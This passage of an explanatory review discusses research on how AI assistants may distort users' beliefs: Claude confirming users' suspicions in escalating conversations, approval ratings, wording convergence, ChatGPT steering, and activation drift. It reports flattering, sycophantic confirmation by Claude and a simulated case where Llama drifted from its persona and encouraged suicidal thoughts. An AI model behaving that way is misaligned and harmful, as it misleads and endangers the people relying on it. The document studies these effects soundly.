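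The researchers were also studying Anthropic's own product and used Anthropic's models as graders. The results don't make Claude look good, so there is no obvious sign that the company's interests shaped them. However, Opus may fail to detect a slant it shares with the models it graded. Outsiders can't re-examine the private conversations, but the researchers published their prompts, so another company could apply them to its own assistant. About 62 per cent of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, and newer models could have higher or lower rates.

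To test whether checking protects people, researchers could grade technical conversations for something this study didn't measure, such as how long a user keeps acting on a wrong diagnosis after a test has failed. They could also compare claims within one domain. In health, for example, they could compare claims about a painkiller's maximum dose, which a user can check on the packet, with claims that stress is causing her tiredness, which she can't easily check.

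### Escalation within conversations

The study has some evidence on how conversations drift. Opus described each of about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. Most summaries showed escalation, in which a user brought a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user returned with a larger one. Conversations about value judgments and actions were mostly stable. Those users tended to ask for one verdict or script after another, without the stakes rising.

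This resembles the spiraling model of Chandra and colleagues, in which each agreeable reply makes the user surer and so makes the next agreeable reply more likely. But it only weakly supports the model, because the sample contains only conversations that had gone badly. If Claude talked someone out of a suspicion in its second reply, the conversation would probably have received a low rating and been left out of this part of the analysis. The instructions for grading beliefs also listed as a sign of distortion increasingly confident speculation that the user gradually accepts, so conversations that escalated were more likely to enter the sample.

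The method adds further uncertainty because Opus judged the trajectory from a summary of each group, not from individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that such summaries weren't always faithful to the transcripts. To get a better estimate, researchers could take every conversation in which a user voices a questionable belief early on, then count how often the belief escalates, stays level or gives way to doubt.

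### Why users approve

Users seem to like these conversations. The researchers graded 563,612 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 per cent of the ratings were positive. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential were rated positively more often than average, and the pattern was consistent across domains.

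Approval was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, since users who think Claude has shown them the truth have no reason to complain. Approval was well below average when users had taken an action they regretted, but the definition almost guarantees this, because an action normally counted only if the user regretted it. The paper also reports low approval for actualised value judgments, although, according to its appendix, the researchers couldn't find a clear example when they tested that classifier.

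The finding fits the experiments in which people preferred an agreeable chatbot, but here the researchers couldn't compare reactions to two different replies, so users might have liked a more cautious answer just as much. People who click the buttons may also be unusual. In the same data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, particularly around June 2025, but this is hard to interpret because the mix of people who click may have changed over that time. The share also rose within the domains where it was already highest, so a change of topics can't fully explain the rise.

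Training assistants on approval could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each, then used one of Anthropic's preference models (the programs that score answers during training) to pick the best. Choosing replies this way didn't change the rate of disempowering ones much, so the preference model did little to encourage such replies or to filter them out.

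### Who adopts whose words

Blevins's study of wording uses no subjective ratings, since a computer can count nouns and pronouns. The table gives average convergence scores for English. A score of 0.10 means that a speaker is 10 percentage points more likely than usual to use a word or word class when the other speaker has just used it.

| Speaker | Common nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Users talking to ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
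| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.103 to 0.104 | 0.020 to 0.022 |
| ChatGPT talking to users | 0.442 | 0.068 |

Users' scores were close to those of people talking to each other, but ChatGPT picked up users' wording far more, with a noun score three times as high. The same imbalance appeared in all eight languages that Blevins studied. Similarly, in the debates that Jiang and colleagues recorded, the model usually conceded more than the person did. When an assistant describes a problem in the founder's own words, it may seem to understand the problem better than it does, and its reply may sound like independent support for her description.

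ChatGPT users scored similarly to people talking to each other, except on negations such as "not" and "never". Users scored 0.081 on these words, while people's scores with each other were too close to zero to distinguish from chance. ChatGPT scored 0.213, and Blevins suggests that users may be responding to that. If the founder writes that the database isn't the problem, ChatGPT may answer with a negation, and she may then use another.

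Convergence did not rise steadily over the conversation. Blevins tested 32 trends, covering users and ChatGPT, both types of word and all eight languages. Ten were statistically significant, some upward and others downward. For example, Russian-speaking users converged more on function words as the turns passed, while Portuguese-speaking users converged less.

A 2026 study by Chen and others, which Blevins discusses, reached a partly different result. In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, users' personal pronouns became progressively more like the model's, but the other features measured didn't show this pattern. Chen and others tested whether users grew more similar to their own assistant than to the speakers in randomly chosen conversations, while Blevins tested whether each reply echoed the message just before it. Both results could be right, since steady echoing can still make two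 speakers more alike. GPT-4o is also newer than the models in Blevins's data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Blevins doesn't break the scores down by topic, so they can't show whether users adapt more when discussing their feelings than when discussing code.

### Who steers the conversation

An assistant can influence a conversation by suggesting where it should go next. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, studied this using the chat histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Participants had to have used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and started at least 100 conversations. They downloaded their histories using the right to copies of personal data under European data-protection law, then donated about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. Most of these conversations took place before the participants knew of the study,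 so the participants had little reason to behave differently.

The researchers looked for ChatGPT replies that ended with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for information. Participants went along with these endings in 18.3 per cent of turns and ignored them in 24.6 per cent, so they went along with about 43 per cent of them. The other 57.1 per cent of turns had no such ending. The share of conversations in which participants went along with at least one rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent, and much of the increase came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

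ChatGPT may have made more suggestions, and longer conversations give people more chances to accept one, so the rise doesn't mean that people became four times as compliant. If participants followed a suggestion in 10 per cent of turns, they would follow at least one in 19 per cent of two-turn conversations and 47 per cent of six-turn conversations. The steering labels also came from GPT-4o and matched human judgments only 75 per cent of the time.

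The definition of steering is broad as well. If the founder reports that her server is slow and ChatGPT asks which database she uses, her answer counts as following its lead, though a human engineer would have asked the same thing. Accepting ChatGPT's offer to draft a message ending the friendship also counts, but it may matter more because she might not have considered that option herself. Similarly, in the writing experiments, people wrote about the topics an assistant suggested even when they used their own words. To learn whether steering contributes to drift, researchers would have to separate requests for facts from suggestions that introduce a new option or opinion.

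Karnam and colleagues also found that people brought ChatGPT a wider range of subjects over time. The share of conversations about programming was 52 per cent lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while the shares about health and mental health were 33 and 19 per cent higher. Some programmers may have moved to assistants inside their code editors. Either way, a larger share of participants' questions to ChatGPT concerned subjects where answers are harder to test. The proportion of participants who treated it as a companion at least once a month also rose, from around 40 per cent to nearly 70 per cent by mid-2025.

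The pattern is consistent with trust spreading from one kind of task to another. A founder whose code keeps passing its tests might start to ask the same assistant about her headaches, and later about her friend. But people could also have broadened their use because newer models were better, they could now talk to them aloud, or other people were doing the same. The researchers measured what participants asked about, not how much they trusted the answers or whether they checked them. Their data could still be used to study how trust spreads, since the histories follow the same people across many tasks for an average of almost two years. For example, researchers could test whether people challenge ChatGPT's medical advice less often in the weeks after it has given them a run of working code.

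### When the assistant changes too

The comparisons between domains assume that people get the same assistant whether they ask about code or a quarrel. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *The Assistant Axis*. They studied model drift in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it produces text.

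The researchers had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations for each one. They then subtracted the average across the characters it had fully adopted from the average for its ordinary behaviour as an assistant. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how close it is to its usual manner. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily.

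They then tracked each model's position through simulated conversations. Bounded tasks, such as coding and how-to questions, kept the models close to their usual manner. The models reliably moved away from it when a user made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama gradually left its usual persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers could reduce such harm by capping activations, which keeps them within their normal range along the axis.

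This offers another explanation for the gap between software and relationships. People who bring their troubles to an assistant may be no more suggestible than programmers, but may get worse answers because the model has drifted. The simulations can't show how much this matters in practice, because the simulated users had no beliefs to change and the three models are older and smaller than the assistants most people use. Sharma and colleagues couldn't look for the effect either, because they graded what Claude wrote without examining its activations.

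Activation capping could help distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could ask volunteers to discuss real conflicts with an open model and cap its activations for a random half of them. The study would need close monitoring because the model could drift in conversations with the other half. If beliefs shifted less in the capped group, changes in the model would be part of the reason personal conversations look riskier. If beliefs shifted equally in both groups, the more likely reason would be the users or the lack of anything to check.
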